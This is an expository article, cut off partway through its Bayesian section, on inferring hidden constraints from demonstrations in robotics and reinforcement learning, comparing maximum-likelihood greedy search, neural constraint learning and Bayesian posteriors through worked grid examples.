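# Inferring constraints from demonstrations: maximum likelihood, Bayesian posteriors and worst-case set bounds

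## What behaviour reveals about hidden constraints

Inverse constraint learning uses examples of an agent's behaviour to infer which states or actions the agent treats as forbidden. The observer knows what the agent wants and roughly how its surroundings work. If a courier who is paid by the delivery goes the long way round a park every day, for example, something in the park is probably closed to couriers. The problem matters in robotics because engineers find many rules hard to write by hand. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over, a rule that is easy to state in words but difficult to write as a function.

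Two research communities infer constraints from demonstrations under different names, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) contrast them in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Control engineers call the problem constrained inverse optimal control. They take the mathematical conditions that any locally optimal route must satisfy and apply them directly to the recorded routes. This takes little data but usually requires known dynamics and a constraint of known shape. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Their methods handle unknown dynamics and constraints of any shape, typically by letting a learner explore, though the learner may break the real constraint while exploring. Both communities face the difficulty that the recorded behaviour usually fits many different constraints.

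### Routes, rewards and constraint sets

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of landing in each next state after an action, and a reward for each state-action pair. On a grid, the states are cells, the actions are moves, and the reward might be minus the distance covered. A route (the literature says "trajectory") is a sequence of states and actions, and its total reward is

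$$R(\xi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Where all rewards are negative it is easier to talk about cost, which is reward with the sign flipped.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint set $C$ as a set of state-action pairs that the agent may not use. To forbid a state, one puts every pair containing that state into $C$. Their example is a general model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road a speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². $C$ treats the legal limit and the physical limit alike, because neither kind of pair will ever appear in that car's routes. Adding $C$ to the model deletes the listed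 actions. If this leaves a state with no actions, any action that leads there for certain is deleted too, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

A demonstration is a recorded route of an agent assumed to respect the unknown constraint. This is a strong assumption, since Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to be free of violations.

When a demonstrator obeys a hard constraint, a single visit to a cell shows that the cell is free. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones, which let the agent incur a high cost on some routes as long as its expected total cost stays within a budget. Inference is weaker under a soft constraint, because a single visit does not by itself show that the cell is free.

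### From a detour to a forbidden cell

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, state the central inference in its plainest form. Take a safe demonstration that is optimal for its task. Any other route from the same start to the same goal that obeys all the known constraints and costs less must break the unknown one, since otherwise the agent would have taken it. Divide the space into cells and write $O(z)=1$ if cell $z$ is forbidden and $0$ if not. Each demonstration and each cheaper route then gives one condition:

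$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstrated route}} O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper route}} O(z)\ \ge 1 .$$

The demonstration shows that every cell it touches is safe, whereas the lower-cost route shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden, not which one. Suppose a grid has 25 cells, so that there are $2^{25}$ candidate constraint sets, and the lower-cost route has seven cells, of which the two end ones are known to be safe. This route eliminates only the candidates that leave all five middle cells free, which is one in 32. A lower-cost route that differs from the demonstration in a single cell can eliminate half of the candidates, because that cell must be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore look for lower-cost variants of short stretches of the demonstration and hold the rest fixed.

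Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases by comparing a route's reward with that of the expert's route. A route with more reward must contain a violation. A route with less reward gives no reason to suspect one, since the expert would have passed it over anyway. In their informal account, a route with exactly the same reward must also contain a violation if it does not overlap with the expert's. This last claim is doubtful, because an agent indifferent between two routes still has to take one of them, and their own formal condition for deterministic experts counts an untaken action with no reward advantage as non-critical. Chou and colleagues follow a safer rule and use only routes that are strictly better than the expert's.

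The newest version of the idea needs no risky data. Zhang and colleagues fit a dynamics model to the expert's own safe routes, use it to generate nearby routes that would have earned more reward, and treat these as synthetic examples of infeasible behaviour. In simulated robot-control tasks, they report better constraint recovery and safer resulting policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. The inference depends on the fitted model's accuracy. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is physically possible, the route's absence from the demonstrations is not evidence of a constraint.

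All of this depends on the observer knowing the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers simplify the problem by assuming they can observe the reward. Without that assumption, a courier who avoids the park may be acting on a preference instead of a constraint.

### A constraint is not a large penalty

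A penalty can produce the same detour as a prohibition. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a small example. Two paths lead to a goal. The shorter passes through a state $s^c$ and earns 10, the other avoids $s^c$ and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. One explanation is that $s^c$ is off limits. Another is that $s^c$ carries an extra reward of $-1-\eta$ for some $\eta>0$, which lowers the shorter path's total to $9-\eta$. Both explanations predict the observed behaviour perfectly, but their predictions can differ when the task changes.

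Now the paths stay the same, but the reward changes so that the longer path earns $9-2\eta$. With $\eta=0.5$, the longer path earns 8 instead of 9, while the path straight through $s^c$ still earns the penalised agent 8.5. The penalised agent therefore switches from the longer path to the one through $s^c$. The constrained agent still takes the longer path, and would do so however little it earned.

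The example shows that the two explanations differ, but not that the constraint is the correct one. The first task shows only that the penalty exceeds 1, so a penalty of 1.5 fits as well as a prohibition, which amounts to an infinite penalty. If the true penalty were 1.5, an observer who inferred a prohibition would send a robot on needlessly long detours. Only behaviour under higher stakes, such as a task where the longer path earns 2, would begin to distinguish the two. The reason for choosing a constraint over a penalty must therefore come from outside the data, and for collisions the choice is easy to defend. Chou and colleagues argue that an autonomous vehicle must avoid a crash absolutely, and that modelling a constraint as a penalty makes it unclear whether a given swerve was meant to avoid the penalty or to improve the route.

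The penalty view still has advantages, mostly computational. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether folding the constraint into the reward can avoid the three nested optimisations that constraint learning usually involves. They find that this trades generalisability for lower complexity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly shows that an observer who ignores an agent's safety constraints can recover a modified reward that absorbs them, but that this reward may be misleading once the constraints no longer apply.

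### Why many constraints fit, and what they share

Even when the observer assumes hard constraints and knows the reward, demonstrations rarely identify a unique constraint. At one extreme, a constraint that forbids everything the agent was never seen to use fits any set of demonstrations. Chou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity in a favourable case, a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region and four demonstrations. There were $2^{25}$ candidate constraints, about 33.5 million. Using only the cells the agent passed through left 262,144 candidates after the first demonstration and 256 after all four. Also using the better routes the agent did not take left 11,648 after the first and 3 after all four.

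No further demonstration can separate the last three candidates. Two cells remain in doubt, and either one or both of them could be forbidden. No task on that grid has a route that passes through just one of the two cells and has a lower cost than the demonstration. Constraints that predict the same behaviour in all the observed tasks are said to be not identified, and these three predict the same behaviour in every task the grid allows.

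Qadri and colleagues found a more systematic ambiguity. A car heading for a tree, too close and too fast to stop, has not crashed yet, but it will. Safe drivers never enter such a state. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids only the real failures and an expert who avoids every state from which failure is inevitable have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two constraints. In their analysis, learning recovers the larger set, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. That set depends on the car's brakes as well as on the tree, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another.

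Since one constraint will not do, it helps to have names for what all the candidates have in common. Let the consistent set $\mathcal F$ be the collection of all constraint sets compatible with the demonstrations under stated assumptions about the demonstrator. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, sort the space by asking what its members agree on. In the language of cells:

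- a cell is guaranteed safe if every constraint set in $\mathcal F$ allows it;
- a cell is guaranteed unsafe if every constraint set in $\mathcal F$ forbids it;
- a cell is undetermined if some allow it and some forbid it.

The inner bound is the set of cells that every consistent constraint allows, which is the same as the guaranteed safe cells. The outer bound is the set of cells that at least one of them allows, so it adds the undetermined cells. If the true constraint belongs to $\mathcal F$, the region that is really allowed lies between the two:

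$$\text{inner bound}\ \subseteq\ \text{truly allowed cells}\ \subseteq\ \text{outer bound}.$$

This inference depends on the assumptions about the demonstrator being correct. Safe cells are also easier to identify with certainty than forbidden ones. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) notes that any safe state can in principle be guaranteed safe, because some safe optimal demonstration always passes through it. Forbidden cells can't always be identified, as the two unresolved cells in the grid show.

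### Four cells and three routes

A much smaller world is enough to compare the methods by hand. An agent travels from a start to a goal, both known to be allowed, by one of three routes. Each of four other cells, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, may be allowed or forbidden, which gives $2^4=16$ possible constraint sets. Every demonstration takes route 2.

| Route | Cells crossed | Cost | Weight | Chance if nothing is forbidden |
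|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ and $q$ | 1 | 9 | 9/13, about 69% |
| 2 | $r$ | 2 | 3 | 3/13, about 23% |
| 3 | $s$ | 3 | 1 | 1/13, about 8% |

Demonstrators break no rules, so $r$ is allowed. That leaves eight candidates, one for each subset of $\{p, q, s\}$ that could be forbidden. Cells $p$ and $q$ correspond to the two stubborn cells in the grid because they lie on the same route and blocking either one closes it. Cell $s$ lies on a route with a higher cost than the one taken.

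How much we can infer about the eight from the demonstrations depends on how the agent chooses. An exact optimiser always takes the best allowed route. It would take route 1 every time if route 1 were open, so a single trip along route 2 proves that route 1 is closed.

The alternative is a noisily optimal demonstrator, who favours good routes without always taking the best. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of an allowed route is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$ and forbidden routes have probability zero. The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the agent follows the reward. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta\to\infty$ it becomes an exact optimiser. Here $\beta=\ln 3\approx1.1$, so each extra unit of cost makes a route three times less likely, which gives the weights 9, 3 and 1 in the table. Forbidding a route removes its weight, and the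 remaining routes share the probability in proportion to theirs. With route 1 forbidden and route 3 allowed, for example, the agent takes route 2 three times in four. One trip along route 2 is weak evidence of a constraint, because it happens 23% of the time even when nothing is forbidden. A long run of such trips with no exception is much stronger evidence.

The three approaches produce different kinds of results from this evidence. Maximum likelihood returns the one constraint set that makes the demonstrations most probable. Several sets may tie or nearly tie, and the usual tie-breaker is to choose the smallest. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the aim as finding the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood, with greedy procedures used because an exhaustive search is intractable. Bayesian inference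 returns a probability for each candidate set, which can be used to calculate the probability that any given cell is forbidden. It requires a prior, which assigns probabilities to the sets before any demonstrations are observed. The worst-case approach returns the inner and outer bounds without assigning probabilities, and it leaves a cell undetermined if the consistent constraints disagree about it.

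## Maximum likelihood: choosing one constraint set

Maximum likelihood scores each candidate constraint set by how probable it makes the recorded routes. Scobee and Sastry applied this idea to constraints, building on Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method for inferring rewards. Much of the later machine-learning work starts from their formula.

### Explaining a detour by removing routes

For a constraint set $C$, the maximum-entropy model gives an allowed route the probability

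$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ allowed by }C}e^{R(\xi')}.$$

Here $Z(C)$ is the total weight of all allowed routes. Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward, so it no longer appears. For $N$ independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\xi_i)},$$

provided that none of the demonstrations breaks $C$. If one does, the whole expression is zero.

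The observer already knows the rewards and the demonstrations, so the product on the right is the same for every candidate. That leaves $Z(C)$, and a smaller $Z(C)$ means a higher likelihood. The only way to shrink it is to delete routes. Write $\Xi_C^-$ for the routes that $C$ deletes and $P_\emptyset$ for the route probabilities when nothing is forbidden. Then

$$Z(C)=Z(\emptyset)\,\bigl(1-P_\emptyset(\Xi_C^-)\bigr),$$

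and the most likely constraint set is the one that removes the largest share of route probability without touching a demonstration. If couriers with no restrictions would cross the park on nine trips in ten, then closing the park explains a courier's detour very well. Closing an alley that couriers hardly ever use explains almost nothing.

An observer wants the most probable constraint set given the demonstrations, but the likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations given the constraint set. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, under which every candidate set is equally probable in advance, so the set with the highest likelihood is also the most probable.

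### Why an unrestricted search forbids everything unvisited

This objective doesn't penalize forbidding too much. Adding a cell to $C$ raises the likelihood if it deletes some routes and leaves it unchanged if it deletes none, unless the cell lies on a demonstrated route, in which case the likelihood falls to zero. So if every combination of state-action pairs is a candidate, the one that forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations always has the highest likelihood. On a 9-by-9 grid, a single demonstration that crosses nine cells would leave the other 72 forbidden.

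Scobee and Sastry consider three ways out. An observer could restrict the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, for example a family of likely unsafe sets computed from the system's dynamics. Another option is to subtract a penalty for the size of $C$, but the number of combinations to compare then grows exponentially. They choose to build the set one small piece at a time and stop early. A piece, which they call a minimal constraint, forbids one state, one action or one feature. (A feature is a property that some state-action pairs have, such as a type of terrain.)

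Liu and colleagues add an explicit size penalty to the method and maximise $\log P(\Xi_C^-)-\alpha|C|$. Scobee and Sastry discuss such a penalty but don't use one. Taken literally, the penalised version, unlike theirs, can never return an empty constraint set, because an empty set removes no routes and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A size penalty is also equivalent to a prior that favours small sets.

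### Building the set one piece at a time

Each round of the greedy algorithm starts from the constraints found so far and computes how a noisily optimal agent would behave under them. It then works forward through time to calculate, for every state, action and feature, the share of routes that would include it at least once. The standard calculation instead counts visits, so a route that passed through a cell three times would count three times. The algorithm excludes anything that appears in a demonstration and picks the remaining state, action or feature with the largest share. It can therefore compare different kinds of rule, such as forbidding a cell, diagonal moves or a type of terrain, by how much route probability each removes.

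Choosing the best combination of pieces is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. The greedy choice comes with a guarantee, however. After $i$ rounds, the probability removed is at least

$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

times what the best possible combination of $i$ pieces would remove. That is 100% for one piece, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it falls towards 63% as the number grows.

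This guarantee bounds the probability removed, but it does not ensure that the algorithm picks the right cells. Suppose the demonstrated route has probability 0.24 and four other routes, $a$ to $d$, have 0.20, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18. Cell $x$ lies on $a$ and $b$, cell $y$ on $a$ and $c$, and cell $z$ on $b$ and $d$. Forbidding $y$ and $z$ removes all four routes, so the demonstrated route then has probability 1. The greedy algorithm takes $x$ first, because $x$ removes 0.40 while $y$ and $z$ each remove 0.38, and it then needs both $y$ and $z$ to finish. After two rounds it has removed 0.58 of the possible 0.76, just within the guarantee. After three it has a needless constraint on $x$, which it has no step to remove.

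### When to stop

The number of rounds decides how much the algorithm forbids, so the stopping rule matters as much as the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry base it on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far predicted frequencies lie from observed ones. If $P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)$ is the fraction of demonstrations that follow route $\xi$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)}{P(\xi\mid C)},$$

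which is zero when the two agree exactly. The algorithm adds a piece only if doing so lowers the divergence by more than a threshold $d$, and it stops at the first piece that fails the test.

Most of this expression cancels when one subtracts the divergence after adding a piece $c$ from the divergence before. The observed frequencies are the same in both, and so are the rewards of the demonstrated routes. What remains is

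$$\text{drop}=\ln\frac{Z(C)}{Z(C\cup c)}=-\ln(1-f),$$

where $f$ is the share of the remaining route probability that $c$ removes. A threshold of 0.1 therefore means "forbid this if it removes more than 9.5% of the remaining route probability". For a threshold of 0.5 the figure is 39%, and for 0.01 it is 1%.

The demonstrations determine only which pieces are eligible, since a visited cell can never join $C$. The test for forbidding an eligible piece depends just on the reward function and the constraints already chosen, not on the number of demonstrations.

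### The four-cell example

The eight candidates left in the small example fall into four groups, because sets that close the same routes make the same predictions.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left open | Chance of route 2 on each trip | KL divergence if every trip takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 3/13, about 23% | 1.47 |
| $s$ only | 1, 2 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| $p$, or $q$, or both | 2, 3 | 3/4 | 0.29 |
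| $s$, together with $p$, $q$ or both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, forbidding either $p$ or $q$ removes 9/13 of the route probability, and forbidding $s$ removes 1/13. The algorithm can choose any piece that removes the most, so an implementation would typically take whichever of $p$ and $q$ came first in its list. If it takes $p$, the divergence falls by 1.18, from 1.47 to 0.29. In the second round, forbidding $q$ would remove nothing, since route 1 is already closed, while forbidding $s$ would remove a quarter of the remaining probability and lower the divergence by another 0.29.

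With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds $s$ and returns $\{p,s\}$. With a threshold of 0.3, it stops and returns $\{p\}$. The demonstrations support $p$ and $q$ equally, but in both cases the algorithm reports $q$ as allowed, only because of the order of the list. A planner using the result on a new task could send a robot through $q$ when $q$ is the cell that is really forbidden.

At any given threshold, the algorithm returns the same set after one trip along route 2 as after a hundred, because the observed frequencies are 100% for route 2 in both cases and so the divergences are the same. If route 1 is closed but $s$ is allowed, an agent takes route 2 three times in four, so a single trip is almost no evidence about $s$. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids $s$ anyway. If $s$ is allowed, the chance that the agent never uses it in a hundred trips is $(3/4)^{100}$, or about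 3 in 10 trillion. With a threshold of 0.3, the algorithm still allows $s$ after those hundred trips.

Scobee and Sastry chose this behaviour deliberately. They considered a stopping rule based on the probability of the demonstrations and rejected it because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations, even when each one is equally probable. However, this dependence lets evidence accumulate. For example, a rule that required the total log-likelihood to rise by at least 3 would forbid nothing after two trips along route 2. It would forbid $p$ (or $q$) after three trips, when the gain reaches $3\times1.18$, and would add $s$ after eleven, when an agent free to use $s$ would have had only a 4% chance of never doing so. This rule would still break the tie between $p$ and $q$ arbitrarily, but its answer would reflect the amount of data.

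### What the experiments found

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moves one cell at a time in any of eight directions, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and is penalized for distance. Some cells also produce one of two features, labelled green and blue. The true environment forbids a feature, certain actions and certain states. Given 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected feature, action and state constraints, all of which were present in the true environment.

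It missed the rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, which takes an agent away from its goal. An agent would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so forbidding it removes almost no route probability, and the test never selects that constraint. The omission does no harm on this task, but if the goal were up and to the left, a planner relying on the inferred constraints would use the forbidden move constantly.

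They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten random draws for each combination. The false positive rate, which is the share of selected constraints that the true environment does not contain, rose as the threshold fell, since a low threshold lets the algorithm accept constraints that remove very little probability. It fell as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted routes matched the observed ones almost perfectly, but many of the selected constraints were false.

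More demonstrations reduce errors, even though the rule ignores sample size, because they cover more cells and each visited cell becomes ineligible as a constraint. Suppose the demonstrator in the example is free to use $s$. The chance that $s$ remains unvisited, and so eligible, is 75% after one trip, 6% after ten and practically zero after a hundred. Repeating a single route does not reduce errors in this way because it covers no new cells.

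In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around a central obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people walking through the empty space and learned a distance-based reward from those walks as a baseline. The algorithm then correctly located the obstacle from the walks around it, though it did not mark every obstacle cell and marked three cells outside it.

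The missing cells are a larger example of the tie between $p$ and $q$. Once the algorithm had forbidden a few cells in the middle, few plausible routes still crossed the rest of the obstacle, so forbidding the remaining cells would have removed little probability. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold would recover these cells but could also add more false constraints. They say that 0.1 struck a good balance on the simulated grid, where they knew the true constraints and could count the errors. An observer inferring constraints from real behaviour usually doesn't know the true constraints, and so can't tune the threshold this way.

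### From a list of cells to a neural network

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of pieces and a known model of how actions lead to states. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements. They represent the constraint as a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and they score a route $\xi$ by multiplying the outputs along it. Putting that product into the likelihood in place of the yes-or-no test gives a function that one can improve by gradient ascent:

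$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr].$$

The first term raises the network's output wherever the expert went. The second lowers it wherever $\pi_\theta$ goes, where $\pi_\theta$ is a policy trained to earn reward under the current constraint. Training alternates between updating the network and retraining the policy. If the policy finds a shortcut that the expert never used, the network's next update marks the shortcut as less allowed, and the policy has to find another route. The two terms cancel where the policy and expert behave alike. In practice the cancellation can be imperfect, and Liu and colleagues note that overlap between the two sets of states can slow training and lead the network to misclassify safe states.

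A flexible network can also drift towards forbidding everything unvisited, so Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity penalty to the objective:

$$-\,\delta\sum_{\xi}\bigl|1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr|,$$

summed over both the expert's routes and the policy's. It pulls the outputs towards 1, in order to favour the fewest constraints that explain the behaviour. (Liu and colleagues print the term with a plus sign, which would reward forbidding more.)

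This penalty does not settle the tie between $p$ and $q$. The likelihood in the four-cell example depends only on the product $\zeta(p)\zeta(q)$, because the two cells always occur on the same route, and the penalty as written depends on the same product. The network can therefore close $p$, close $q$, or lower both. If both outputs begin at the same value and nothing else distinguishes the cells, gradient ascent lowers them together. With the same data, greedy search would then mark one cell as forbidden and the network would mark two.

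Liu and colleagues describe each output as the probability that an action is feasible, but it doesn't measure how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. The likelihood in the gradient is averaged over demonstrations, so a hundred identical trips affect the outputs no more than one does. An output's final value depends on $\delta$, the network and when training ends.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In a grid world with a rectangular track, the agent collects 3 points for each golden tile it drives onto. An agent that knows no constraints steps back and forth on a single tile, while the expert drives round the track as intended. Two simulated robots from a standard test suite earned reward for distance covered, and a hidden constraint forbade them from going too far backwards, which was the easier direction. The more complex robot, Ant, has 113 state dimensions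 and 8 action dimensions. On these tasks, agents using the learned constraints matched the expert's performance. A baseline adapted from imitation learning did equally well, so we cannot tell from performance on the original task which method found a better constraint.

The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues took the constraints learned from Ant and gave them to new agents, a simple point-shaped robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only agents using their method's constraint reached expert-level reward. The baselines' constraints led to zero violations, but the resulting agents earned even less than an agent trained without constraints, whose episodes ended at its first violation. A constraint that forbids far too much would also be expected to produce zero violations, so a low violation count alone is weak evidence that a method has recovered the right constraint. However,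 the true constraint in these transfer tests was a single straight boundary, which is easy to learn.

### When actions have uncertain results

Both methods rely on a formula that is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. If a robot crosses an icy path beside a drop, for example, the formula gives a high probability to any route with a high reward. That includes routes where the robot avoids slipping only by luck, as if it could choose not to slip.

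McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, fix this with the principle of maximum causal entropy, which lets each choice depend only on what the agent knows at the time. They compute the agent's behaviour backwards from the end of the task:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E\bigl[V_{t+1}(s')\bigr],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_{a\text{ allowed}}e^{Q_t(s,a)},$$

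and the agent picks action $a$ with probability $e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$. The expectation averages over slips before the agent chooses, so it gets no credit for luck. The quantity $e^{V_0}$ at the starting state plays the part of $Z(C)$. For each candidate the algorithm calculates the ratio of the new value to the old one and adds the candidate with the lowest ratio, at the same order of computational cost as the deterministic version.

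When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that might always slip can't be sure of never entering a forbidden state. McPherson and colleagues therefore let an agent take an action if its chance of landing in a forbidden state $x$ is at most $\psi(x)$, a risk tolerance that they infer along with the constraint. They prove that a lower tolerance always fits at least as well, provided that it doesn't rule out a demonstration. The method therefore reports the largest risk that the expert took in the demonstrations, subject to a floor that leaves every state at least one allowed action. This extends the tendency to forbid everything unvisited to risks that the expert never took. For example, if the expert never faced a situation worth a 20% risk, the estimate will fall below 20% even if the expert would accept that risk.

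McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction, with the tolerance fixed at 0.25. The first three constraints raised the likelihood drastically. The gains dropped off after the fourth, but stopping there would have missed the fifth, which was also a true constraint. The sixth was false, a state on the edge of the region that the demonstrations covered. The researchers say the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step, though they note in a figure caption that it failed to find others outside the demonstrated region.

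In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues note that this algorithm must enumerate the whole constraint set, which is impractical for large or continuous environments. Their method instead trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its average behaviour, measured by a set of learned features, close to the expert's. Each feature has a weight that rises when the policy accumulates more of that feature than the expert does, and the weighted sum of features is the learned constraint cost. The method handles continuous states and random outcomes, and it returns a single cost function. Baert and colleagues say that Bayesian methods treat uncertainty with more nuance but are limited to simple environments, which helps explain why methods that return one answer have remained the default.

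### Single answers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied these ideas to harder problems, and the result is still a single constraint set. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a learned constraint to train a safety filter, a component that overrides a robot's controller when the robot is about to do something dangerous. They train the constraint function towards $-1$ on states the expert visited and towards $+1$ on states a simulated policy visited. They then label a state as unsafe if its value is above a cutoff, which is 0.6 for a simulated quadrotor, 0.4 for a car and 0.3 for an inverted pendulum.

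Under their squared-error loss, where the function cannot separate the policy's visits from the expert's, its best value is the policy's visits minus the expert's, divided by their total. At a cutoff of 0.6, a region is therefore labeled unsafe when the policy's visits outnumber the expert's by at least four to one. Only the ratio matters, so four visits against one and 400 against 100 produce the same label. In four simulated tasks, the resulting filters outperformed two earlier methods and came close to filters trained on the true safety labels. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the expert avoids safe states for some other reason, the method learns those states as forbidden too, making the learned constraint larger than the true one.

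In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) keep Scobee and Sastry's greedy search but drop the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. In their grid world, some agents prefer grass and others prefer rocks, and none may enter water. The method sorts unlabelled routes into groups, learns a reward for each group, and searches for constraints that explain all the groups at once. From 20 routes on a 6-by-6 grid, it correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither kind of agent had visited.

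They call choosing the stopping threshold arguably the most critical step in using the method. Because the gain in total log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, they divide it by that number so that one threshold suits datasets of any size. Like the KL rule, this discards the information about how much evidence there is. Of the four thresholds they compare, the highest, 2.0, gives the fewest false positives. By the formula above, for a single group with a fixed reward, the method would accept a constraint at that threshold only if it removed more than 86% of the remaining route probability. In the four-cell example, the method would return an empty set even after a hundred trips along route 2, although an unconstrained agent would produce that record with a probability of about $10^{-64}$.

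Shah and colleagues report that, with a threshold of 0.05, the method found on average 95.5% of the truly forbidden states across 50 random datasets, and that 87% of the states it marked were forbidden. The output does not indicate which of the marked states are false constraints.

Even the methods furthest from the original algorithm produce a single answer. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* learns a single policy instead of a constraint set, and that policy weighs caution against the reward of routes that may include unsafe steps. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) train a single neural constraint. They note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning offers few theoretical guarantees of how accurately it recovers constraints, and for constraints of known shape they analyse how errors in the fitted dynamics affect the result.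 Even an observer who knew the dynamics exactly could not tell $p$ from $q$.

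## Bayesian inference: a probability for every constraint set

An observer who uses Bayesian inference doesn't have to choose between $p$ and $q$, because sets that explain the demonstrations equally well can all stay in the result. Bayes' rule gives each constraint set its probability:

$$P(C\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'}P(\mathcal D\mid C')\,P(C')}.$$

The likelihood $P(\mathcal D\mid C)$ is the one Scobee and Sastry maximise. $P(C)$ is the prior, and the denominator adds up the same product over all candidates so that the probabilities sum to 1.

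### The four-cell example

Suppose each cell has a prior probability of 0.5 of being forbidden, independently of the others. All 16 sets then start out equally probable. One trip along route 2 eliminates the eight that forbid $r$, and each remaining set has a posterior probability proportional to the chance of route 2 under it. As calculated for maximum likelihood, those chances are 3/13 for one set, 1/4 for another, 3/4 for three sets and 1 for the other three. These weights add up to 5.73, and the six sets that close route 1 account for 5.25 of that. The probability that $p$ or $q$ is forbidden is therefore 5.25/5.73, or 0.916. After ten such trips, each weight is raised to the tenth power.

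| Forbidden | Before any trip | After 1 trip | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ or $q$ (or both) | 0.75 | 0.916 | above 0.999 |
| $p$ | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| both $p$ and $q$ | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.333 |
| $s$ | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.947 |
| $r$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for $q$ are the same as for $p$. Unlike the greedy algorithm's result, these probabilities depend on the amount of data. One trip barely moves $s$ from its starting value, while ten move it most of the way to 1.

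The probability that $p$ is forbidden levels off at two-thirds, however many trips the agent makes, because two of the three combinations that close route 1 forbid $p$. The prior alone determines this limit.

### Inferring the constraint set and the penalty together

With 81 cells there are $2^{81}$ constraint sets, about $2.4\times10^{24}$, which is too many to sum directly in the denominator. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) avoids the sum by drawing samples from the posterior. Its method, Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), represents a constraint set as a vector with one entry per state, 1 if the state is forbidden and 0 if not.

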